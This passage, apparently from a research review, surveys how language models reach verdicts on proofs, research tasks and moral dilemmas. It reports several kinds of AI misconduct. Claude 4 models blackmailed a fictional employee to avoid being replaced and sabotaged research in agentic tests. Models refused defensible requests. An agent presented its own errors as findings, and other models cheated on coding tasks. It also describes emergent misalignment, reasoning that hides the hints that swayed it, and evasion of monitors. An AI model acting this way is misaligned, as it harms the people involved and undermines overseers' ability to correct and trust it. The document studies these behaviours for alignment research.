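| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

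The table is only a rough guide because agents that share their results don't make independent attempts. Its figures also depend on someone being able to recognise a correct proof. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 10,000 attempts produce about ten correct proofs and 9,990 wrong ones. A referee who accepted every correct proof and only 1% of the wrong ones would pass about 110 proofs, of which 100 would be wrong. Lean removes nearly all of these errors. It is also a stricter check than the one in grid puzzles, where a program can fit all the examples and still follow the wrong rule.

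Checking the parts of a proof helps even more. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten. Its chance of getting all 20 right in one attempt is one in 10²⁰. If the model can check each step before starting the next, it needs about ten tries per step, or 200 in total. In practice it needs more, because a checker can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads towards the theorem.

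However, filtering doesn't explain where the candidates come from. Random strings of symbols would practically never contain a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, however many a computer generated. The model must have been able to propose the new code, even if it did so rarely and discarded thousands of other ideas. More than half of the October papers had no Lean code, so the model must often have relied on less formal ways of recognising a good argument. To estimate its success rate, we would also need to know how many problems it tried and failed to solve, which a collection of solved problems leaves out.

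### What each account can still explain

Retrieving similar cases can give a model definitions, known theorems and standard techniques, much as training documents supplied the method for finding the slope of a line, but it can't produce a proof that nobody has written.

Each step is valid because it follows the rules, but the rules allow an enormous number of next steps and don't determine which one is useful. The chess network had the same problem on boards full of knights and rooks, where its moves were mostly legal but poorly chosen.

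Deliberation comes closest to describing the whole process, since the agents develop a candidate, look for mistakes, and repair or abandon it. But deliberation needs a source of good candidates, which for Klein's fire commanders was recognition. Structural analogy is a plausible source of some of the agents' candidates, such as the ideas from a distant field in the Erdős problem. None of the accounts in the first section explains in any detail how the model thought of the new code.

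### Research without a proof checker

Models do much worse on ordinary research. The research group Epoch AI gave six of them tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met this standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the criteria on average and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also had trouble picking out the most important findings, and preferred their own output to better human work.

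The lack of an exact check could explain much of this. Nothing like Lean can confirm that a research plan is good, so the model has to judge its own candidates. If it prefers its own work to better work, producing more candidates won't help much. An earlier round of the study fits this explanation: in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones.

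But some of the errors were easy to check. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Looking at a few of the empty runs would probably have revealed the mistake, but Astra either did not look at them or misread what it saw.

AI agents can also fall short when success can be measured precisely. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a new technique for training AI models. The best attempt achieved 15% of the gains from a recent human technique that the models had never seen, even though the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The agents could measure their progress, but each measurement required an experiment, which makes thousands of attempts expensive. A low score also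 doesn't show which part of an idea is at fault, whereas Lean identifies the step that fails.

Other differences between the studies make a direct comparison unfair. OpenAI used unreleased models for its mathematics, and described the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. It also used far more agents. More computing power alone might not close the gap, since *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a study of automated research agents, concluded that compute was not the bottleneck.

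Mathematicians had also supplied the question that OpenAI's model worked on. Khot stated the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, and other researchers spent two decades working out what would follow from it, so the model did not have to judge whether the problem was worth solving. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a study in which 936 agents spent twelve weeks writing papers on topics set by 35 human laboratories. The agents could check nearly all the results by running code, and they reliably found errors when they did. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. But the agents had few new ideas, and running code could not show them whether a result was worth finding.

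## Moral verdicts and the reasoning written before them

Nothing can confirm a moral verdict the way the proof checker Lean can confirm a proof, so researchers compare a model's verdicts with people's, or check whether the verdicts stay the same when only irrelevant details change. Models often write out reasons before giving a verdict. This may be deliberation, but a model could also settle on a verdict first and then write reasons that fit it.

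### When a rule may be broken

Most people object to cutting in line but make exceptions, even in situations they have never met. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) collected 148 short cases of this kind in a dataset called MoralExceptQA. The cases concern three rules, including one the researchers invented, which bans cannonballing into the pool at a summer camp. The researchers varied whether breaking the rule would defeat its purpose, who would benefit and who would be harmed, then asked people in the United States whether breaking it was acceptable.

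| Rule | Case | Said yes |
|---|---|---|
| No cutting in line | A traveller's flight leaves in three hours | 5% |
| No cutting in line | A diabetic customer urgently needs sugar | 88% |
| Leave other people's property alone | A stranger offers Hank $100 to break all his neighbour's windows | 3% |
| Leave other people's property alone | A stranger will kill Hank's son unless Hank paints over a mural by his neighbour's daughter | 87% |
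| No cannonballing, because splashes ruin the art | A small child makes a big splash but no noise | 32% |
| No cannonballing, because noise distracts the art class | A bee is attacking a child | 70% |

The design makes copying difficult, because a small change can reverse the verdict. If the camp had banned cannonballing because of the noise, the small child's quiet jump would have done no harm.

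The models had to predict the majority's answer. Jin and colleagues asked InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, a series of questions about each case, covering the purpose of the rule, whether this breach would defeat that purpose, and what people stood to gain or lose. They added each answer to the prompt for the next question, and the last question asked for the verdict. This raised the model's F1 score, which is lower when a model neglects one of the two possible answers, from 54 to 64.

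Writing out reasoning steps before the verdict raised InstructGPT's accuracy only from 64% to 66%, and always answering "no" would have scored 61%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the cases about waiting in line. The steps mainly changed the kind of mistake the model made. The share of its errors that involved forbidding something most people allowed fell from 99% to 67%.

Jin and colleagues also checked whether similarly worded cases got similar verdicts, as a crude form of retrieval would predict. The correlation was 0.19 overall but 0.90 for cases about a bathroom line. The low overall figure is weak evidence against retrieval, because the model nearly always said "no" and so its verdicts varied little. Its explanations look more like rule use, since 79% of them quoted the rule without mentioning the new circumstances.

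### Exceptions in newer models

Newer models still favour rules, but details of the situation can weaken that preference. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that 19 of 22 models preferred to follow the rule in plain versions of the scenarios, and that most companies' newer models did so more strongly than their older ones. Adding details about consequences, emotions or relationships shifted most models towards breaking the rule, so those models were not applying it to every case that met its condition.

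The prompt can also determine how a model decides. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, tested four reasoning models on 240 cases about AI assistants. In one, an assistant needs an old work email from the private archive of Chloe, a colleague who can't be reached. Without it, the whole team, including Chloe, stands to lose a large bonus and two years of job security. The researchers' standard was what the people affected would agree to, which can be formalised as the option with the highest product of gains:

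mutual benefit = gain to person 1 × gain to person 2 × …

An option that gives two people gains of 4 and 4 scores 16. Gains of 9 and 1 score only 9, although their total is larger, and an option that gives somebody nothing scores 0.

When prompted to apply simple rules, the models did badly on cases where breaking the rule would benefit everyone. When prompted to simulate a negotiation between the people affected, they were almost always right. DeepSeek R1, for example, left Chloe's email alone under the first prompt and retrieved it under the second. The same model can therefore use a rule or deliberate, and its verdict changes accordingly. However, the negotiation prompt described the standard the researchers had used to set the correct answers, and instructed the models to ignore any prior assumptions about rights. The high scores show that the models could carry out the procedure, but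 they don't show that it gives better moral judgements.

Without such a prompt, recognising that a rule is bad often makes little difference to what models do. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote 1,290 requests for help with evading rules. Most were defensible, because the rule was unjust, illegitimate or unfairly applied, or because the user had a good reason to break it. Across 18 model configurations, the models declined to help with 75.4% of these defensible requests, although they discussed what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of their responses. They helped with 4.2% of requests to evade sound rules, so the merits of the rule had some effect. GPT-5.4 helped in 9.7% of the defensible cases with reasoning switched on and 9.9% with it off.

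The 57.5% figure is probably too high, because human reviewers were less willing than the AI grader to count a response as discussing the rule's faults. A model may also decline to help without judging that people should obey the rule, since it can't check the user's story and may have learned to avoid certain kinds of request whatever it concludes about the rule.

### Details that should not matter

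A rule that doesn't mention the weather should give the same verdict in rain and sunshine. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant material changes models' moral verdicts by placing a short story or picture before a moral question. They used 60 of these distractors, some pleasant, some neutral and some unpleasant, such as a story about a foul smell. The questions ranged from everyday conflicts to whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

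In dilemmas with a clearly better option, putting an unpleasant story in the prompt lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose that option by more than 30 percentage points. Pleasant and neutral stories lowered it too, and no model's drop was much more than 10 points larger with unpleasant stories than with neutral ones. Most of Llama's drop therefore came from having any story in the prompt. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant change in its judgements of other people, but unpleasant stories made it more likely to break moral rules in the dilemmas with a clearly better option.

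These shifts count against pure rule use in the small models, and also against sound deliberation, since a foul smell earlier in the day doesn't change the consequences. Retrieval can explain them if the story affects which remembered texts seem similar. Another possible explanation is that the model predicts what a person in the user's mood would do, which is closer to playing a character than to any of the three main accounts. Qwen3-4B did this when it wrote that a bad experience with a roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, and took that into account when choosing. Reasoning reduced the effect of the stories in the clear dilemmas but didn't remove it.

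Other models' moral judgements differ from their predictions of what people will do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six models about someone who witnesses a crime by a stranger, acquaintance, friend or relative. The models predicted that people would often fail to report those close to them. When asked what they would do themselves, the models mostly chose to report, which matched what they judged to be right.

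The form of the question can matter as much as a story. A model that answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" should answer "no" to "Do you oppose?". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured departures from this in ten leading models, using 20 established dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Let p₁ be the probability that the model endorses an action when "yes" means endorsing it, and p₂ the probability when "no" does:

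lean towards the action = p₁ + p₂ − 1

pull towards "yes" = p₁ − p₂

Suppose a model endorses sacrificing one person to save several 30% of the time in the first form and 90% in the second. Its lean is 0.2, slightly in favour, but its pull is −0.6, a strong tendency to say "no" whether or not "no" endorses the sacrifice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a combined bias of −0.91, where −1 is the extreme, with −0.70 coming from the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed last.

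Reasoning changed these biases but did not reliably remove them. When the models instead stated their decisions in their own words, those decisions matched separate numerical ratings well, with a median correlation of 0.87. So the models usually have a fairly stable leaning on a dilemma, which a single yes-or-no question can hide.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Models gave more uniform answers than people did when choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) repeated experiments in which people made this choice between patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Across 14 such choices, 17.31% of people's answers went against the majority. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

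That comparison is between many people and one model asked many times, so some of the gap reflects disagreement between people rather than individual hesitation. The researchers also offered a coin flip as an option, which tests hesitation more directly. People used it in most scenarios, while the models rarely did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

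A further experiment suggests that the models were so decisive because some of them judged by a single trait. The models compared eight patient profiles that combined age, drinking and general health. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. People also generally favoured younger patients, but might choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer.

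A rule such as "choose the younger patient" would produce this behaviour, and so would retrieval that gave nearly all its weight to age. Deliberation fits less well, because weighing the consequences for each patient should sometimes end in a near tie. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Small models learned to hesitate more easily than they learned when to hesitate. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four of them on 3,960 human decisions, some of which were to flip a coin instead of choosing. The best model, Qwen3-14B, improved from 45% to 66% accuracy at predicting new decisions by the same people. A decision tree, which is a set of if-then rules, reached 64%. After training, the models did flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice.

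### Which considerations models raise

If models ignored important considerations, their verdicts could hardly come from good deliberation. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, examined this with MoReBench, a public set of 500 dilemmas, each with a philosopher's checklist of points that a good analysis should cover. Earlier researchers had marked models' free-form answers against these checklists and found many points missing. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write checklists themselves, as the philosophers had, and tested the results on 100 dilemmas.

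| Model | Philosophers' points covered in a free-form answer | Covered in a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The models' checklists also contained points that the philosophers had left out. On 100 dilemmas chosen because the philosophers seemed to have many points of their own, comparisons with 11 models found 5,748 points that only the model raised and 2,542 that only the philosopher raised. Of these, 878 and 917 respectively were about consequences, so the models' surplus came from other kinds of points.

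These results make ignorance an unlikely explanation for poor moral verdicts. But an AI judge decided which considerations matched the checklist, and broad checklist items are easy to match. Llama 3.2 3B came suspiciously close to Claude Opus 4.6, within eight points. An irrelevant story also changed Llama's choices by more than 30 percentage points, so listing the right considerations evidently doesn't ensure that they decide the verdict. The lists are compatible with all three accounts, since a model could recall the considerations from similar dilemmas, derive them from general principles or work them out from the case.

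### Does the reasoning produce the verdict?

In the study of witnesses to crimes, the models had to answer before giving a reason, so the stated reason can't have produced the answer. Reasoning written before a verdict could have produced it, and the simplest way to check is to compare the verdicts models give with and without reasoning first.

On Huang's dilemmas, Claude Opus 5's ratings moved by an average of only 0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1, when it reasoned as much as possible. The model apparently reached nearly the same position without writing out any reasoning. These dilemmas are well known, however, so its training data may have included discussions of them.

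Reasoning had more effect in *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), which tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open OpenAI model, on 264 scenarios where following a rule would harm someone. The researchers compared the model's immediate choice with the action it took after reasoning. They also asked it separately, again with reasoning, which action was right. In 31 scenarios the two choices conflicted and this separate judgement clearly favoured one of them. In 25 of those, it favoured the action taken after reasoning. Some of the changes could be due to the immediate choice and the later action being measured differently.

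A more direct test is to interfere with the reasoning. Suppose a model writes that a customer is diabetic, that serving her first will delay the others by a minute, that they would agree to this, and that she may therefore cut in line. A researcher can cut the text off after the first step and ask for a verdict, or change "a minute" to "an hour" and let the model continue. If the verdict changes, the model was relying on the later steps; if it never does, those steps probably did not produce it, though the model may do the same work internally as well as on the page. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used both methods on an early Claude model, which depended heavily on its written steps in some tasks and hardly at all in others.

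Researchers can also ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B when given the hint, the hint influenced it, and an honest account of its reasoning should mention the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this with multiple-choice questions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment similarly never mentioned the defendant's character, though it had influenced their decisions.

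The hint test shows that reasoning can leave out a cause of the answer, but not that the rest of the reasoning had no effect. Its hints are also artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked factual questions in both directions, such as whether one place is further south than another, and then the reverse. A model that answers "yes" both times, with an argument each time, must be fitting at least one argument to its answer. GPT-4o mini showed this kind of pattern in 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning in only 0.04%. But factual questions have checkable answers, so Claude's low rate may not carry over to moral questions.

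### When the steps are necessary

The main reply to these results is that the models could answer the questions without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) distinguish reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it. They repeated the hint experiment with clues that took several steps to decode. The models then had to work through the clue in writing, which revealed that they were using it.

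Earlier cases support this reply. Qwen3 weighed legal distinctions much better when it wrote out its reasoning, and GPT-2 did better on unfamiliar sums once it wrote out the columns. Writing down intermediate results lets a model carry out a calculation that needs more successive steps than its fixed number of layers can perform in one pass.

A model can decide whether a diabetic customer may cut in line before it writes a word, either by recognising the case or by applying a rule with an exception for emergencies. Written steps are more likely to matter in a dispute with many parties and conflicting documents, where the model has to establish what happened before it can judge it. Even there, the argument that written steps matter is getting weaker, because the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly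 solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

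## Ethical dilemmas that an AI agent was not trained on

An AI agent with access to email and files may blackmail someone to protect its goal, even if it condemns blackmail when asked about it. In 2025 Anthropic published a test in which a model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that it will be replaced. In one version, the model has the goal of serving American interests and reads that an employee called Kyle, who is having an affair, is about to wipe it. It can threaten to expose the affair or let the company wipe it. Similar tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. All the people and companies in these tests are fictional.

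In one test, Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in Anthropic's safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Nobody in the test asks the model to do anything harmful. It comes across the opportunity for blackmail in emails, and if it doesn't take it, it has to accept being replaced. The setting and the stakes were therefore new to the model, although it had surely read many times that blackmail is wrong.

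### Refusals, reasons and advice

Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios that closely resembled the tests, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. If the model copied the nearest cases it remembered, this training should have solved the problem.

The researchers then generated responses with added instructions to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly and oppose deception, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant still refused every time, but it now discussed its values instead of ignoring the temptation. Training on these responses cut misconduct to about 3%.

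The last set of examples looked quite different from the tests. In each one, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight asked the model for advice. The model had no tools, and the dilemma was the user's.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals of similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
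| Refusals with reasoning about values | About 29 million | About 3% |
| More refusals with reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice worked only when its reasoning was good. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

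Training on near-copies of the tests also did not reduce misconduct on a wider automated assessment that the researchers had kept out of training. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on that assessment. Anthropic had also used near-copies to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations very different from the test it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Those two models differ in other ways too, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

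These results are evidence against the idea that models judge new situations by recalling examples that look similar, because the most similar examples helped least when they lacked reasons. But the results don't rule out structural analogy. A user who could get ahead by evading oversight is in much the same position as an agent that could save itself by blackmail, and a model might apply the reasoning from the first case to the second. A model applying a general principle about honesty or oversight would produce the same result.

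The model's written reasoning looks like deliberation both before and after the training. One model that chose blackmail called it an "ethical gray area" and decided that the stakes justified it. After training on the advice, the model listed five options, including spreading the gossip about Kyle and complaining about the rushed timeline, and decided to comply. Written reasoning does not always determine what a model does, but if it did here, the training changed which considerations the model gave the most weight.

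### Identical examples, different values

Good examples often fit more than one principle. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations can determine which principle a model learns. They trained models on many artificial documents discussing a model spec, which is a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. They did this during midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text, and fine-tuning.

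In their simplest experiment, they wrote two specs that recommended the same cheeses for different reasons, one because the cheeses were affordable and the other because they were part of American culture. They trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same statements, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. The copy trained on the affordability spec then preferred affordable art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

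The cheese examples were identical, so the documents must have caused this difference by determining how each model generalized from the examples. However, the documents discussed the underlying value directly, so the models did not have to discover it. They only had to connect it with the preferences they were learning and apply it to new subjects. Models trained on the documents without the cheese examples applied the value less consistently.

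Li and colleagues then wrote a spec that explains how fear of being replaced can distort judgement, and tested it on scenarios like the one with Kyle. They compared it with a method that fine-tunes a model on good answers with written reasoning, without the documents.

| Model | Before | Good answers with reasoning | Documents, then good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
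| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

With enough fine-tuning examples, the method without documents caught up on Qwen3-32B, so the documents may mainly save data.

Reasons learned this way can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who followed a charter of fairness rules, and another described clerks who chose the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments where both policies led to the same choice. When the policies later conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time.

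The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with ones where the clerk broke the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, even though it had read 190 million tokens of documents about it. In conversation, though, it still recited the charter and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as before.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow rules that it had read about but not seen applied in fine-tuning. For two such rules, the charter documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain was smaller when the documents described those rules without worked examples. The experiments suggest that a few contradictory examples can undo much of what a model has learned from explanations, though they used a simple fictional task and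 usually one training run per condition.

### The character the model plays

Another explanation for these results is that models decide new cases by working out what a certain character would do, as set out in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). On this account, a language model learns in pretraining to predict what many kinds of people and fictional characters, including science fiction robots, would say. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and the model answers users by predicting the Assistant's behaviour. Each training example is also evidence about the Assistant's character, so if the Assistant lies in one situation, the model should expect it to lie in others.

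This account is partly compatible with the other three, since a character may follow rules, remember precedents or weigh consequences. But it predicts that a model's behaviour will depend on which character the model is supposed to be, even when the facts and options stay the same.

Kutasov and colleagues found such an effect by changing the AI's name. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a random name instead of Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. The researchers suggest that the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models revert to tendencies from pretraining when developers train them further.

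The name doesn't change the harm that sabotage would do or any rule against it, so the result fits the persona account well. But retrieval can also explain it. If the name Claude appears in many of the safety examples, a test that uses that name is more similar to them than a test that uses another name.

Changing the stories a model has read tests the persona account more directly. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail.

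A similar experiment, described in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), had less success. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that make good choices, and another copy on as many documents about AIs that make bad ones. The first copy behaved better than the second on questions similar to the documents, but the difference mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations and agent tasks.

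The blackmail test was a partial exception, because the copy trained on documents about good AIs did better than the one trained on documents about bad AIs. But both did better than a copy trained on neither set. If a model simply imitated the AIs described in its training documents, the documents about bad AIs should have made it do worse. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make the model more sensitive to questions of AI safety. OpenAI used no other safety training in this experiment, so the result doesn't show how such documents would work in a full training process like Anthropic's.

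### Bad behaviour that spreads

The most striking evidence for the persona account is an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. The researchers also produced the effect in a version of o3-mini by rewarding wrong answers, without showing the model any examples of them. In their written reasoning, some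 of the resulting models referred to playing another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

Copying the nearest example can't explain why a model trained on bad car repair advice would suggest robbing a bank, since the advice contains no bank robberies. A very general rule, such as "give harmful answers", could explain it. To test whether a model has learned such a rule or adopted a character, researchers can keep the answers the same and change what they imply about the speaker. Betley and colleagues presented the insecure code as material for a security course, and the wider misconduct largely disappeared. The persona account predicts this result, because a teacher who supplies bad code for a lesson isn't malicious.

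Training on insecure code does not always make a model give harmful answers more often than training on the educational version does. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), models trained on insecure code gave harmful answers to 1.8–5.2% of questions, while models trained on the educational version did so for 4.5–8.0%. The models were much smaller than GPT-4o and the rates were low, which makes a difference harder to detect.

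Wang and colleagues also looked for the character inside GPT-4o. They broke down the model's internal activity into separate features and found one they called the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. This suggests that fine-tuning strengthened something the model had learned in pretraining. The change is also easy to reverse, since training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misconduct caused by insecure code.

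Nadaf went further and removed the suspected character during fine-tuning. To find it, Nadaf had a model read the same text twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Blocking these differences throughout harmful fine-tuning lowered the rate of harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions in that activity had no effect. Adding the differences to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. But blocking the differences also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, so it may have stayed harmless only because the training taught it little.

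Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that only some models fine-tuned on harmful data describe themselves the way they behave, though all of them should if fine-tuning selects one bad character. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model whether it was more like a well-behaved or a badly behaved AI.

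| Harmful training data | Chose the badly behaved AI | Gave a harmful answer in at least one of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice, medical advice, extreme sports | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |

The last three models also tended to disown their harmful answers. The one trained on insecure code recognised its harmless answers as its own 97% of the time, but its harmful ones only 14%. These models may be playing a character who lies about itself or has a false idea of its own behaviour. But if the persona account can explain every mismatch this way, it predicts very little about what models will say about themselves.

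It is also unclear where the bad character comes from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features in four open models that could cause emergent misalignment, and searched a million web documents for text that activated them. They found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written stories did not reliably make the models misbehave, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers based on them did. The persona account can partly explain this difference, because an answer to a user shows how the Assistant behaves, while a story shows only how a villain behaves. Something in the phrasing of AI-written text may also matter.

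### Good behaviour that spreads

Good behaviour can spread in the same way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better responses instead of giving it answers to imitate. They replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual training with difficult conversations and rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and caution about risks. The model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of safety and benefit than one given the same amount of ordinary training.

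In a stricter experiment, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. One of these gave the model programming tasks that it could complete only by cheating. Its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, which is a large gain, but it still cheated often.

The conversations alone did not produce these gains. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not significantly improve on any of the ten evaluations they checked. More frequent refusals explain only part of the improvement. The new model refused 23.9% of prompts in the safety evaluations and 2.7% of everyday requests, while the ordinary model refused 13.2% and 1.5%. But when the researchers counted only prompts that neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

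The researchers attribute the transfer to broad traits that affect behaviour in many areas, which fits the persona account. A model trained to admit uncertainty about a diagnosis could become the kind of character that also admits it can't solve a programming task. But it could equally have learned a general rule that applies to both health advice and programming, such as "don't claim more than you have done". The experiment shows that the model learned something general, but doesn't show whether it learned a rule or a character.

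### Fictional tests and real conversations

A model may behave well in the blackmail test because it recognises that it is being tested. The scenario is easy to recognise as a test, since proof of an affair arrives just when the agent needs something to bargain with. Kutasov and colleagues could rule out that their models had read about the scenario in pretraining, because pretraining ended before Anthropic published it. But a model can also recognise a test by its style, and training on near-copies might teach it what such tests look like.

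To address this problem, Jagadeesh and colleagues based 16 of their 53 evaluations on real conversations, with private information removed. The model improved on 14 of the 16, so recognising artificial tests can't explain all of its progress. But its average gain on these 16 was only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 across all 53, which implies about 11.5 on the other 37. Real conversations may leave less room for improvement, or part of the gain on the other 37 may depend on prompts that look like tests.

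Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. If a model treats an implausible scenario as fiction, it may blackmail Kyle because that makes a better story, and the test would then overstate how likely it is to do so in a real company. Either way, the percentages do not measure how often an agent would blackmail someone at work.

Most of these studies also come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which tested their own models and chose many of the evaluations. Other researchers can't repeat the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 or OpenAI's internal models because they don't have the weights or training data. Baines and colleagues, who work outside both companies, had to rely on open models and public descriptions of the method. They acknowledge that the companies may have better versions of it. Their results and Anthropic's could therefore both be right.

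### Rules or judgement

According to Li and colleagues, some of the differences between OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution reflect a disagreement about whether developers should give a model clear rules or cultivate values and judgement that it can apply in context. Neither document is final. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* quotes OpenAI's aim for the Model Spec to cover only the next three months or so, and Anthropic's expectation that the constitution will change in important ways.

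The argument for judgement is that no list of rules can cover every situation. A model that knows why a rule exists can work out what to do when the rule doesn't mention the situation, or when following the rule would defeat its purpose. Without such judgement, a model can act like those that refused to help people evade unjust rules, even while discussing what was wrong with the rules.

The case for rules is that judgement can go wrong in the situations that matter most. The model that decided to blackmail Kyle weighed the consequences and concluded that its goal was important enough. A firm rule against threats would have prohibited the blackmail however important the goal seemed. People can also predict what a rule requires and check whether a model followed it, which is much harder with a general instruction to act wisely.

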